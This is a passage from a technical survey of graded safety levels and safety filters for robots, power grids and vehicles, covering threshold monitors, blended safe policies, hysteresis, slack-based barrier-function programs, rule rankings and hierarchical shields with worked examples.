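The monitor receives the distance and force between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, whether anyone is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. Its four thresholds are a warning distance, a shorter stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. The distance sets an initial level of safe, warning or danger. The other readings can raise this level but never lower it. Speed above the maximum raises it to at least warning, force above the maximum raises it to at least danger, and an emergency signal raises it to emergency.

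The worst single violation sets the final level, and violations do not add up. For example, if the robot is too fast and a person is also inside the warning distance, the level is still only warning.

| Level | Permitted responses | Response the monitor selects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
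| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

The table always permits a stricter response than the level requires, which assumes that stopping is never more dangerous than moving. This assumption is mostly reasonable for a robot arm, although an arm that has trapped someone's hand against a surface might keep pressing after it stops. It would be wrong for a quadrotor, which falls if its motors stop.

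Rashid proves that the monitor never selects a response that the table forbids at the current level, and that it lets the robot continue only when the level is safe. The *minimal-intervention theorem* adds that for every response $a$ permitted at the current level,

$$\text{severity}(\text{selected response}) \le \text{severity}(a),$$

where severity numbers the four responses from 0 (continue) to 3 (emergency stop).

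Unlike the minimally interfering shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the monitor has no model of how the robot or the person moves, so its response is "minimal" only in the sense that it is the mildest entry in the table. If a person is just inside the stop distance and walking away, the monitor stops the robot, even if slowing down would have been enough.

The theorems hold for every state and every choice of thresholds. With a stop distance of one centimetre, the monitor would still satisfy every theorem, and the robot would hit people. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs the system and does not model how the sensors produce their readings. The proofs rule out programming mistakes, such as a combination of readings that lets the robot continue despite excessive force. With four levels and four responses, a careful reader could probably find such mistakes by eye, so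 the method should be more valuable for more complicated rules.

Rashid ran the monitor on seven invented situations. It let the robot continue when nobody was present or a person was at a safe distance. It reduced speed when a person was inside the warning distance or the robot was too fast, and triggered a protective stop when a person was inside the stop distance or the force was excessive. The emergency signal triggered an emergency stop. These responses match the table, but the runs involved no robot or live sensors, so they did not measure how quickly a robot would respond or how many collisions the monitor would prevent.

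Separate limits on distance and speed also ignore that the distance needed to stop depends on speed. The cart from the first section brakes at 2 m/s² and has a speed limit of 4 m/s. The monitor's stop distance must be at least 4 metres, because the cart needs that much room to stop from its speed limit. The monitor would then also stop a cart moving at 1 m/s when it is 4 metres away, although that cart needs only 25 centimetres. A stop distance that grows with speed would avoid this, but the monitor's configuration holds a single number.

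A response can also transfer the decision to a person. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines four safety tiers for laboratory robots. A robot may carry out harmless tasks alone, must verify or correct its work in low-risk situations, must stop and alert someone to moderate-risk hazards, and must refuse high-risk tasks. Refusal makes sense because the tiers classify the requested task, which the robot can decline before it moves.

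### The operating states of a power grid

Power engineers have assigned responses to safety levels for about fifty years. *Operating under stress and strain* (Fink and Carlsen, 1978) defined control objectives for different levels and types of emergency. The classic scheme has five states.

| State | Condition of the grid | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Within limits, and would stay there after any single failure on a list | Run the grid as cheaply as they can |
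| Alert | Within limits, but a listed failure could break them | Shift generation or add reserves |
| Emergency | At least one limit broken, grid still in one piece | Act fast to get back within limits, if necessary by disconnecting some customers |
| In extremis | Limits broken and the grid coming apart | Disconnect customers and split the grid into islands to save what they can |
| Restorative | The collapse has stopped | Reconnect equipment and customers step by step |

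In both the normal and the alert state, every voltage and power flow is within its limits, but in the alert state one more failure could push some of them past those limits. An alert state resembles a critical state in the scheme of Hans and colleagues, where one wrong action can make the system unsafe, except that the danger comes from equipment failure instead of the controller's action.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes a version of this scheme law, replacing the in extremis state with a blackout state. A grid is in the alert state if, for example, its reserve capacity has been down by more than 20% for more than 30 minutes and the operator cannot compensate. It is in the blackout state if the operator's area has lost more than half its demand, or has had no voltage for at least three minutes and this has triggered the restoration plan.

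Unlike the robot monitor, these definitions take into account how long a condition lasts and what operators have already done. A brief dip in reserves does not change the state. The grid is in an emergency as soon as operators activate any measure of their defence plan, even if the measure has already brought every reading back within limits. This presumably prevents operators from calling a grid normal while it depends on emergency measures. A failure that makes required tools or facilities unavailable for more than 30 minutes is also an emergency, whatever the voltages are, and this condition concerns what the first section calls confidence.

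The grid enters restoration from an emergency or a blackout when operators start to carry out the restoration plan. The state therefore depends on what operators are doing as well as on the readings, and the same voltages can occur in both an emergency and restoration. According to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021), operators then reconnect facilities and customers while gradually bringing frequency and voltage back within limits, and the grid can return to either the normal or the alert state.

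A robot could enter a similar state after an emergency stop, with its own slow restart routine. The rules that Rashid describes have no such state, and a robot could apparently return to full operation as soon as the signal cleared and its other readings were fine.

### Blending two policies instead of switching

A table that assigns a fixed response to each safety level makes the controller's behaviour change abruptly at each threshold. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that abrupt changes are bad for a controller that is still learning. When a filter replaces unsafe actions with a fixed safe one, many different proposed actions lead to the same result, so the controller learns little about which was better.

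Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the learner's action $a_{\text{task}}$ with the action $a_{\text{safe}}$ of a safe controller:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on a safety margin $m$, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. To compute the margin, the designer builds a simple feedback controller from a linear model of the machine, then finds an ellipsoid of states that the machine never leaves under this controller and in which the controller breaks no constraint. The margin shrinks as the state approaches the edge of the ellipsoid.

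Cao and colleagues start from the smallest weight that keeps the chance of an unsafe action below a chosen level. Let $\mu$ be the average margin that the learner's random actions would leave, $\sigma$ the spread of that margin, $\beta$ the number of spreads the designer wants in reserve, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ the margin that the safe action would leave. If the learner's action falls short, the weight should be

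$$\lambda^* = \frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{m_{\text{safe}} - \mu + \beta\sigma}.$$

The numerator is the learner's shortfall, and the denominator is the gain from switching completely to the safe action. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\beta = 2$ and $m_{\text{safe}} = 0.3$, the shortfall is 0.1 and the gain is 0.4, so the safe controller gets a quarter of the weight.

The spread is hard to estimate reliably during learning, so AutoSafe uses a simpler formula with the same general behaviour:

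$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

The sharpness $p$ determines how late the weight rises. The program learns it together with the task, within a range of 1 to 25.

| Margin $m$ | Weight, $p = 1$ | Weight, $p = 5$ | Weight, $p = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
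| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mixing also reduces exploration near the boundary. At a weight of 0.6, the random variation in the learner's actions falls to 40% of its usual amount.

At the largest $p$ the blend is almost a hard switch, and the program chooses $p$ to earn more reward. In the cart-pole tests, $p$ rose as the task's target moved further from the position that the safe controller steers towards, so the program learned to delay the safe controller's influence when it interfered with the task. The safety argument does not depend on $p$, because the blend only changes what happens before the boundary. At the boundary, the safe controller takes over completely, as it would in a binary filter.

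Averaging two safe actions can also produce an unsafe one. If the task policy steers left around a pillar and the safe controller steers right, averaging the two with equal weights drives the robot into the pillar. The derivation of $\lambda^*$ assumes that the margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions, which excludes such cases.

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, had already blended a safe policy with a learned one, but they trained the safe policy's weight to maximise reward. This weight starts near 1 and falls in each state as the learned policy improves there. In their own simulations, the method kept the system safe during training even when some parameters of the safe policy's model were off by more than 60%.

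Cao and colleagues compared these approaches on two tasks. A cart-pole had to keep its cart within half a metre of the centre and its pole within 45 degrees of upright, and a quadrotor had to reach a target without leaving a box. The numbers below are averages over five training runs, and the violations are totals for all of training.

| Method | Cart-pole reward | Cart-pole violations | Quadrotor reward | Quadrotor violations |
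|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 478.6 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 2,437 |
| Hard switch to the safe controller | 384.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 50 |
| Barrier-function filter | 448.2 | 43.8 | 132.4 | 877 |
| Weight trained on reward | 473.7 | 39.8 | 88.8 | 47,150 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |

The hard switch is the most informative comparison because it uses the same safe controller and boundary as AutoSafe. It was just as safe on the cart-pole but earned about a fifth less reward, and it barely learned the task on the quadrotor. A separate cart-pole experiment, in which the task's target was 10 or 20 centimetres from the safe controller's, helps to explain this. The frequency of hard switches stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's estimates of its future reward became much less accurate. Under AutoSafe, the safe controller's weight kept falling.

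The barrier-function result is weak evidence about barrier functions in general, because the filter used the raw constraints as its barrier function without checking that the motors could always satisfy the resulting condition. Its quadratic program often had no solution near the boundary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the filter. The poor result for the weight trained on reward is easier to interpret. Violations rose sharply as the weight on the safe policy fell, since nothing forces that weight back up when the margin is small.

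AutoSafe also trained a controller on a physical cart-pole, with a Raspberry Pi issuing commands 50 times a second. Over three runs, performance improved and the weight given to the safe controller declined.

### Small corrections before a takeover

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, combines fixed levels with gradual correction. Its guardrail checks each action of a robot policy without retraining the policy. A neural network estimates the risk of a collision and, separately, a penalty for getting into situations that tend to precede one. If the risk is low, the guardrail allows the action. If the risk is moderate, it searches for a nearby action and uses it only if that action lowers the estimated collision risk by a set amount. If the risk is high and the robot is very close to an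 obstacle, a recovery policy takes over. The guardrail does not intervene if the robot is already moving away from the obstacle.

Chen and Nan tested each kind of intervention alone in two simulated mazes to find out whether both are necessary. The table shows the share of runs with at least one collision, averaged over three random seeds.

| Intervention | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
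| None | 62% | 63% |
| Small corrections only | 46% | 46% |
| Recovery only | 42% | 51% |
| Both | 31% | 40% |

Recovery alone did better than small corrections in the medium maze, but small corrections did better in the large one, where longer corridors left more time to correct the course early. Combining the two worked best in both mazes, and the share of runs that reached the goal hardly changed.

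In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to carry an object over a wall. Without a guardrail, the arm was in collision for 26.8% of time steps. Recovery alone reduced this to 3.3%, and adding small corrections reduced it to 0.5%. Out of 150 runs, 9 were collision-free without a guardrail, 108 with recovery alone, and 130 with recovery and corrections. With the corrections, the recovery policy also acted 10.8 times per run instead of 12.6, which suggests that some early corrections made a takeover unnecessary. Chen and Nan trained each version only once on this task, so they caution that the difference between the guardrails with and without corrections could be due to chance in training.

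The maze results are better evidence that a middle level is useful. However, four in ten runs in the large maze still included a collision, which shows that graded levels guarantee little when every level relies on a learned estimate.

### Choosing the thresholds

Some thresholds can be calculated from physics. Suppose the cart travels at up to 4 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and checks its surroundings ten times a second, and a person may walk towards it at 1.5 m/s. The cart can travel 0.4 metres before it detects the person, and then needs 4 metres to brake. This takes up to 2.1 seconds, in which the person covers 3.15 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the stop distance has to be 7.75 metres, almost twice the braking distance. The warning distance must be greater still, so that the cart can slow down before it has to stop.

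Other thresholds come from data. For the robot arm, Chen and Nan recorded how close two reference policies brought the arm to the wall, one that avoided the wall and one that ignored it. They chose distances that clearly separated the two policies and checked them against contact distances measured in the simulator. An arm within 2.7 centimetres of the wall counted as colliding, and one within 4.7 centimetres counted as unsafe.

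A single takeover threshold can be very hard to set. Chen and Nan also ran Recovery RL, the two-policy method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, on the robot arm. With a risk threshold of 0.5, 6% of runs had a collision, but the arm never completed its task. With a threshold of 0.8, the arm completed 92% of its tasks but collided in 97% of the runs. With their own guardrail, the arm completed 95% of its tasks and collided in 13% of the runs.

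AutoSafe also has a threshold, which the designer uses to set how far inside the ellipsoid the safe controller takes over completely. At a threshold of 0, it takes over at the edge, and at a threshold of 1, it is always in control. Cao and colleagues tested five thresholds on the quadrotor and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross uneven ground.

| Threshold | Quadrotor reward | Quadrotor violations | Four-legged robot reward | Four-legged robot violations |
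|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 | 1.0 | 3,485 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 564 | 0.2 | 2,550 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 694 | 0 | 1,479 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1,417 | 0 |

The four-legged robot shows the expected trade-off, since every increase in caution reduced reward. For the quadrotor, more caution improved both reward and safety up to a threshold of 0.5, the value used for the quadrotor results in the earlier table. The best threshold therefore depends on the machine and the task, and a designer may have to find it by testing.

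The violations at a threshold of 0 also show that the guarantee did not always hold at the edge. One likely reason is that the safe controller's certificate relies on a linear model. Another is that the quadrotor receives commands only 50 times a second, so it can cross the edge before the next command arrives.

### Switching back and forth at a threshold

Suppose a cart follows a person who walks away from it at 1 m/s. If the gap is at least 2 metres, the level is safe and the cart drives at 1.5 m/s. If the gap is smaller, the level is warning and the cart slows to 0.5 m/s. The controller updates ten times a second, and for simplicity the cart changes speed instantly. The gap then shrinks by 5 centimetres per update at the higher speed and grows by the same amount at the lower one.

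With a single threshold, the cart changes speed at every step. The usual fix is *hysteresis*, which means using separate thresholds for entering and leaving a level. Here the cart enters the warning level when the gap falls below 2 metres and leaves it only when the gap reaches 2.5 metres.

| Time | Gap, one threshold | Speed | Gap, two thresholds | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 2.00 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.00 m | 1.5 m/s |
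| 0.1 s | 1.95 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.95 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 2.00 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 1.95 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.05 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 s | 2.00 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.50 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 2.3 s | 1.95 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.95 m | 0.5 m/s |

The cart now changes speed every 1.1 seconds instead of every 0.1 seconds. On a real machine, rapid switching wears out motors and brakes. Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can also destabilise a machine that either controller alone would keep stable.

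If 2 metres is the smallest gap from which slowing down is sure to work, the designer has to keep the entry threshold there and move only the exit threshold outwards. Centring the band on 2 metres, with entry at 1.75 and exit at 2.25, would reduce switching just as well but would let the cart get too close before slowing. The drawback of moving only the exit threshold is that the cart sometimes drives slowly when the gap is 2.4 metres. The band also has to be wider than the sensor's error, or noise alone will make the level switch back and forth.

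Chen and Nan use this method in their mazes. The recovery policy can take over when the robot is less than 0.25 distance units from a wall, and it returns control when the distance reaches 0.35. It can keep control for at most 20 steps. This limit prevents the robot from staying in recovery forever, but the original policy can then regain control while the robot is still too close to the wall.

A waiting time also works, as in the 30-minute rule for grid reserves. Waiting before a machine moves to a higher level uses up the safety margin, since a cart at 4 m/s travels 2 metres during a half-second wait. Waiting before it returns to a lower level only reduces performance, so the sensible rule for fast machines is to raise the level immediately and delay lowering it.

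Hysteresis requires memory, but Rashid's monitor evaluates each state independently. Adding hysteresis would invalidate the minimal-intervention theorem unless the level itself included that memory. For example, at a gap of 2.3 metres, a cart that had just been closer would still drive slowly, although its current readings permit it to continue. Rashid leaves monitoring over time to future work.

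In this example, a continuous weight removes the switching. If the controller blends the two speeds using AutoSafe's formula with $p = 5$ and a margin that falls from 1 at a gap of 3 metres to 0 at 2 metres, the cart settles about 2.14 metres behind the person and drives at a steady 1 m/s. Blending works only for responses that can be averaged, such as speeds, so a choice between "continue" and "refuse the task" or "call an operator" still needs a threshold.

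### Whether the next response still works

Each threshold has to leave enough room for the next response to succeed. AutoSafe meets this condition if its model is accurate, because the safe controller takes over while the machine is still in a region where that controller can keep it. Assigning a response to each level does not by itself meet the condition, and a graded scheme can cause a collision that a binary filter would have prevented.

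Suppose the designer of the 4 m/s cart wants a smooth ride. At the warning level, the cart slows gently at 1 m/s² until it reaches 2 m/s. At the danger level, it brakes fully at 2 m/s². Slowing from 4 to 2 m/s takes 6 metres and stopping from 2 m/s takes 1 metre, so the designer sets the danger threshold at 1 metre and the warning threshold at 7 metres. A cart that approaches a wall from more than 7 metres away passes through both levels and stops just as it reaches the wall.

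Now someone steps onto the track 5 metres ahead of the cart and stands still. At that distance the cart is at the warning level, so it slows gently for 4 metres. It is still moving at 2.8 m/s when full braking begins, and it hits the person at 2 m/s. Full braking from the start would have stopped it a metre short of the person.

The designer set the thresholds on the assumption that the cart would always enter the warning level at its outer edge. The designer can avoid this problem by defining the danger level as every state from which the gentle response would fail. At 4 m/s, the danger level then includes every distance under 7 metres. As in predictive shielding, the controller can check this at run time by simulating the gentle response followed by full braking, and brake fully at once if the simulated sequence fails.

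## Ranking safety requirements that cannot all be met

The previous sections graded states. A designer can also rank the safety requirements themselves, which matters when no available action satisfies all of them. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks into a car's lane. The car cannot stay in its lane, keep above the minimum speed and avoid a collision all at once. A reasonable driver would slow down or, if the next lane is free, move over.

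### Two constraints with no common solution

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 12 metres ahead. Stopping at 8 m/s² would take 14 metres, so the car has to steer. It keeps its speed and will pass the pedestrian in 0.8 seconds. The pedestrian is walking towards the car's path at 1.5 m/s. For simplicity, the controller sets the car's sideways speed $u$ directly, and $u$ is positive when the car moves away from the pedestrian.

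Let $h_1$ be the car's sideways clearance from the pedestrian beyond the required minimum, and $h_2$ the distance it has left to the lane line. At this moment $h_1$ is 0.4 metres and $h_2$ is 0.2 metres, so the car meets both requirements. Their rates of change are

$$\dot h_1 = u - 1.5, \qquad \dot h_2 = -u.$$

With a gain of 2 per second, the barrier condition $\dot h \ge -2h$ gives one limit for each requirement:

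$$u \ge 1.5 - 2(0.4) = 0.7, \qquad u \le 2(0.2) = 0.4.$$

No speed satisfies both requirements, so the quadratic program that normally finds the closest permitted action has no solution, and the filter has no command to issue.

Some conflicts of this kind come from tuning. With a gain of 3 per second, the limits would be 0.3 and 0.6 m/s, and the program would have a solution. But the combined room, $h_1 + h_2$, is 0.6 metres, and the pedestrian reduces it at 1.5 m/s whatever the car does. It reaches zero after 0.4 seconds, and from then on the requirements contradict each other at any gain.

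A designer who can rule out conflicts does not need a ranking, so it makes sense to check for the tuning problem first. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) gives the general test, which is that a set defined by several barrier functions is forward invariant exactly when every state in it has an action that satisfies all the constraints together. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) selects gains that keep the program solvable even when several requirements limit the same direction of action. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) points out that the test is trivial for robots whose controller sets their speed directly, because standing still satisfies every constraint, provided that the robots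 have not already broken one. This no longer works if something else, such as a pedestrian, is moving. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) reports that the program can fail for fleets of uncrewed boats because the boats start too close together or because wind and currents push them towards each other.

### Paying for a violation

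The usual remedy is a slack variable, which the graceful car controller also used to permit violations for a penalty. If both constraints in the example have one, and the nominal controller wants to drive straight on ($u_{\mathrm{nom}} = 0$), the program becomes

$$\min_{u,\,\delta_1,\,\delta_2} \; u^2 + p_1\delta_1^2 + p_2\delta_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \ge 0.7 - \delta_1, \quad u \le 0.4 + \delta_2.$$

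This always has a solution. If the best speed lies between 0.4 and 0.7 m/s, it is

$$u = \frac{0.7\,p_1 + 0.4\,p_2}{1 + p_1 + p_2}.$$

| Pedestrian weight $p_1$ | Lane weight $p_2$ | Sideways speed | Pedestrian slack | Lane slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.70 m/s | 0.004 | 0.296 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.55 m/s | 0.153 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.40 m/s | 0.297 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 m/s | 0.350 | 0 |

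The ratio of the weights determines which requirement the car violates. With equal weights of 100, it violates both conditions. It approaches the lane line too fast and still leaves too little room for the pedestrian. With weights of 1, driving straight matters as much as either requirement, and the pedestrian's clearance suffers most.

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) recommends a very large weight, such as $10^{12}$, so that the slack is non-zero only when the program would have no solution without it. This prevents the program from violating a constraint just to follow the nominal controller more closely, but it does not settle a conflict between two constraints. If both have a weight of $10^{12}$, the car still moves at 0.55 m/s. The paper therefore advises designers to put slack only on constraints that are low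 priority or that the system may violate. In the fleet of boats, the program adds slack only to the constraints that make it unsolvable, and penalizes that slack heavily so that the boats quickly return to a safe distance.

Slack weakens the guarantee. If the slack on a requirement never exceeds $\delta$, then $\dot h \ge -\gamma h - \delta$, and a system that starts with $h \ge 0$ cannot fall below $h = -\delta/\gamma$. At a gain of 2, slack that never exceeded 0.153 m/s would therefore leave the pedestrian at most 8 centimetres short of the required clearance. But nothing in the program limits the slack, and here it grows as the pedestrian keeps walking. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also notes that slack ensures the program has a solution, but not that the resulting action is safe.

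Many designers keep the safety constraint hard and allow slack only in the task constraint, with a penalty on the slack. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) cites a proof that, in a standard quadratic program of this kind, no penalty weight, however large, guarantees that the system will settle at its target.

### Strict rankings

If only the lane constraint has slack, the car moves at 0.7 m/s for any positive lane weight. The weights no longer determine which of the two requirements takes priority, because the designer has already ranked the requirements.

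Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, tested two versions of this idea on a four-legged robot. Its route crossed an area with heavy boxes and an area of artificial turf with a lighter box. Avoiding the heavy boxes ranked higher. In the simpler version, the program enforced this requirement and penalised slack on the other. The robot reached its goal but hit the light box. In the second version, the program first calculated how well the lower requirement would be met if it were the only one, and then penalised any departure from that result. The robot reached its goal and avoided both kinds of box, but strayed further from the planned route. The penalty weight still set the balance between the lower requirement and the task. Lee and colleagues chose it by running simulations with random values. In simulation, too large a weight sent the robot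 so far off its route that it struggled to return.

With three or more requirements, a single program with several slack variables proved too sensitive to the weights. The proposed alternative is to solve a sequence of programs. Each program finds the slack for one requirement, and later programs must keep that slack fixed, so no lower requirement can improve at the expense of a higher one. However, each fixed slack adds an equation that the action must satisfy. A robot with two inputs generally has only one possible action left after two such equations, so a fourth requirement could no longer affect what it does.

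Xiao and colleagues rank whole trajectories instead of single actions. They sort the rules of the road into classes, ranked from most to least important, and rules in the same class count equally. To compare two trajectories, they take the most important rule that each one violates. The better trajectory is the one for which this rule is less important. If the two rules are in the same class, the trajectory with the smaller violation is better. In their example, a car has to pass a parked vehicle. One trajectory comes too close to the vehicle, and two others leave the lane, with violation scores of 0.1 and 0.4. The trajectory with a score of 0.1 is the best, and the one that comes too close is the worst, however small its violation.

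To find the best trajectory, the program first tries to satisfy every rule. If it cannot, it relaxes the least important class of rules and starts again, then tries the next combination. With $N$ classes, there are up to $2^N$ combinations. This version also requires the future movements of every other road user as input. With a parked car, a moving car and a pedestrian, the program found a solution once it relaxed the minimum speed. A version that used only sensor data from within 20 metres of the car stopped behind the parked car, because staying in the lane ranked above keeping up speed. Xiao and colleagues had to shift the parked car slightly to get the controlled car past it.

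They note that a rule requiring the car to reach its destination would have made this unnecessary. That rule would have to rank above lane keeping, though. If it ranked below, a strict ranking would not let the car cross the line by even a centimetre, however long the delay, whereas a weighted program would allow the crossing once the delay was long enough.

### Partial rankings and PoSafeNet

Some requirements have no natural order, such as a robot's requirements to avoid each of three pillars. A *partial order* ranks some pairs of requirements and leaves others unranked. *Rulebooks*, a framework for driving rules, use a closely related structure. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines trajectory $x$ as at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. A strict ranking is the special case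 in which every pair of rules is ranked, and a weighted sum is the case in which all rules have equal rank. If $x$ is worse on one rule, $y$ is worse on another, and the two rules are unranked, neither trajectory is better and the controller needs another way to choose.

Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, let a neural network learn this choice. The designer supplies the partial order, and the network learns to imitate an expert controller. It has several output branches, called heads. Each head proposes an action and then corrects it for one requirement after another, starting with the lowest-ranked. For a requirement of the form $A_j u \ge c_j$, the correction moves the action to the nearest point that satisfies it:

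$$\Pi_j(u) = u + \frac{\max(0,\; c_j - A_j u)}{\|A_j\|^2}\,A_j^{\top}.$$

The last correction always takes priority. In the pedestrian example, the head starts with a sideways speed of 0. The lane limit of 0.4 m/s leaves this unchanged, and the pedestrian limit then raises it to 0.7 m/s. If the order were reversed, the lane limit would cut the speed from 0.7 back to 0.4 m/s.

Each head uses a different order that agrees with the designer's ranking. After training, the controller uses either one head or a fixed mixture of all of them. It never solves a quadratic program, so conflicting requirements can't leave it without an action. However, the formula ignores the machine's limits, so the motors may be unable to carry out the action.

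The corrections used by Wong and colleagues can violate a lower requirement unnecessarily, although they say that their method does so only when a higher requirement makes it necessary. For example, a robot starts with a proposed speed of zero. A low-ranked requirement says that it must move east at 1 m/s or more, and a high-ranked one says that its northward speed must be at least its eastward speed. The first correction gives 1 m/s east. The second moves this to the nearest permitted point, 0.5 m/s east and 0.5 m/s north, which violates the low-ranked requirement. A quadratic program would have found 1 m/s east and 1 m/s north, which satisfies both.

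Their theorem guarantees only that an action that already satisfies a requirement will keep satisfying it unless the correction for a higher-ranked requirement breaks it. The theorem assumes that correcting for one of two unranked requirements never breaks the other. Mixing heads needs further assumptions because the average of two safe actions may be unsafe. If two requirements need opposite actions, Wong and colleagues say that the designer must rank or combine them. This makes a partial order much less appealing, since requirements can safely be left unranked only if they don't conflict. Their own example of an unranked pair, the left and right edges of a lane, requires steering in opposite directions. For this reason, they describe their driving results as empirical and claim a formal guarantee only for the other two tasks.

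The first of those tasks was to steer a simulated robot past three round obstacles, with noise in its controls. Over 100 runs, PoSafeNet always produced an action and never violated a requirement. Without slack, three earlier methods that enforce all constraints in one quadratic program had a solution at every step in only 35% to 78% of runs. Adding slack let one of them match PoSafeNet on both measures, but it ended further from the goal (15.4 units compared with 11.0) and took over 20 times as long to compute.

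In the second task, a two-jointed arm had to respect its joint limits, which ranked highest, and keep its tip away from an obstacle. PoSafeNet met both requirements throughout. The best competing method also respected the joint limits but entered the forbidden area. Since the arm could meet both requirements, the task does not test what PoSafeNet does when one must be given up.

The driving task does require sacrificing one requirement for another. A simulated car had to pass two parked vehicles using only camera images, and avoiding a crash ranked above staying in the lane. BarrierNet, in the table, is one of the earlier methods that use a single quadratic program.

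| Method | Runs with a crash | Time out of lane |
|---|---|---|
| BarrierNet, both requirements | 100% | 0% |
| BarrierNet, lane requirement deleted | 0% | 29% |
| PoSafeNet, lane keeping ranked highest | 59% | 0% |
| PoSafeNet, fixed order with obstacles highest | 0% | 32% |
| PoSafeNet, single learned head | 0% | 37% |
| PoSafeNet, mixture of heads | 0% | 20% |

Swapping the order of the two main requirements changed the result from no crashes to crashes in most runs. Learning how to treat the unranked pair had a much smaller effect. Deleting the lane requirement also prevented every crash, and the car spent less time out of its lane than with PoSafeNet's single head. Only the mixture clearly reduced that time further, and it has the weakest formal guarantee.

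### Shields that add one limit at a time

Requirements can form a hierarchy without any of them being given up. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields in levels. The lowest level limits only the machine's position. Higher levels add limits on its speed, then its acceleration, then jerk and higher rates of change.

They calculate these rates from a list of recent positions. With one time step as the unit of time, speed is $s_t - s_{t-1}$, and acceleration is the difference between two successive speeds, $s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}$. Level $i$ therefore applies to $i$ consecutive positions. A sequence of properties $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_k$ forms a hierarchy if

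$$\varphi_i(s_1, \dots, s_i) \text{ holds} \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi_{i-1}(s_2, \dots, s_i) \text{ holds}.$$

If a stretch of movement is acceptable at one level, it is still acceptable at the level below after its oldest position is dropped.

Suppose a car moves along a road in whole metres, one step per second, and must not go beyond 9 metres. It may move at most 3 metres per step, and its speed may change by at most 1 metre per step between steps. If its last three positions are 0, 3 and 6, it can move to 8 and then 9, and stop there. If they are 1, 4 and 7, it has to move at least 2 metres to 9 and then at least 1 metre to 10, which is too far. The sequence 1, 4, 7 breaks no limit, but every continuation eventually does. A shield that enforces only the position limit would allow this sequence, because it treats the car as able to stop instantly.

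The program solves the position level first, with the same elimination procedure as an ordinary shield. At each further level, it repeats the elimination, considering only sequences whose most recent positions were not eliminated at the level below and only actions that the lower level permits there. Cano and colleagues prove that this yields the same shield as solving the top level directly, and that the shield is as permissive as possible. To enforce limits up to the $k$-th rate of change, the shield has to store the last $k$ positions, and they prove that storing fewer is sometimes not enough.

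The experiments used a simulated car on a grid, with random disturbances and a limit of 60 seconds for computing each shield. On a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, the level-by-level method took 19 seconds and the direct method took 48, while the standard construction, which stores one more position, ran out of time. In that case, lower levels had removed about 90% of the sequences at each later stage. Where they removed none, neither method was consistently faster. The level-by-level method took 1.4 seconds to the direct method's 1.9 in one such case, and 3.9 to 3.7 in another. On some large instances, all three methods ran out of time.

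Cano and colleagues also counted violations when the car drove past an obstacle. With a shield for position and speed only, the car violated the acceleration level 5.2 times per run on average and the jerk level 9.4 times. With the shield for all the limits, it violated none. Such a shield makes the car drive more slowly and turn more gently, because it has to satisfy all the limits at once.

The higher levels of the hierarchy only ever remove actions, which is the opposite of what a ranking does in a conflict. If the car somehow reaches 7 metres after positions of 1 and 4 metres, the acceleration-level shield permits no action, much like the quadratic program in the pedestrian example. A ranking would let the car brake harder than the comfort limit to stay short of 10 metres.

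### Who sets the order, and what survives a sacrifice

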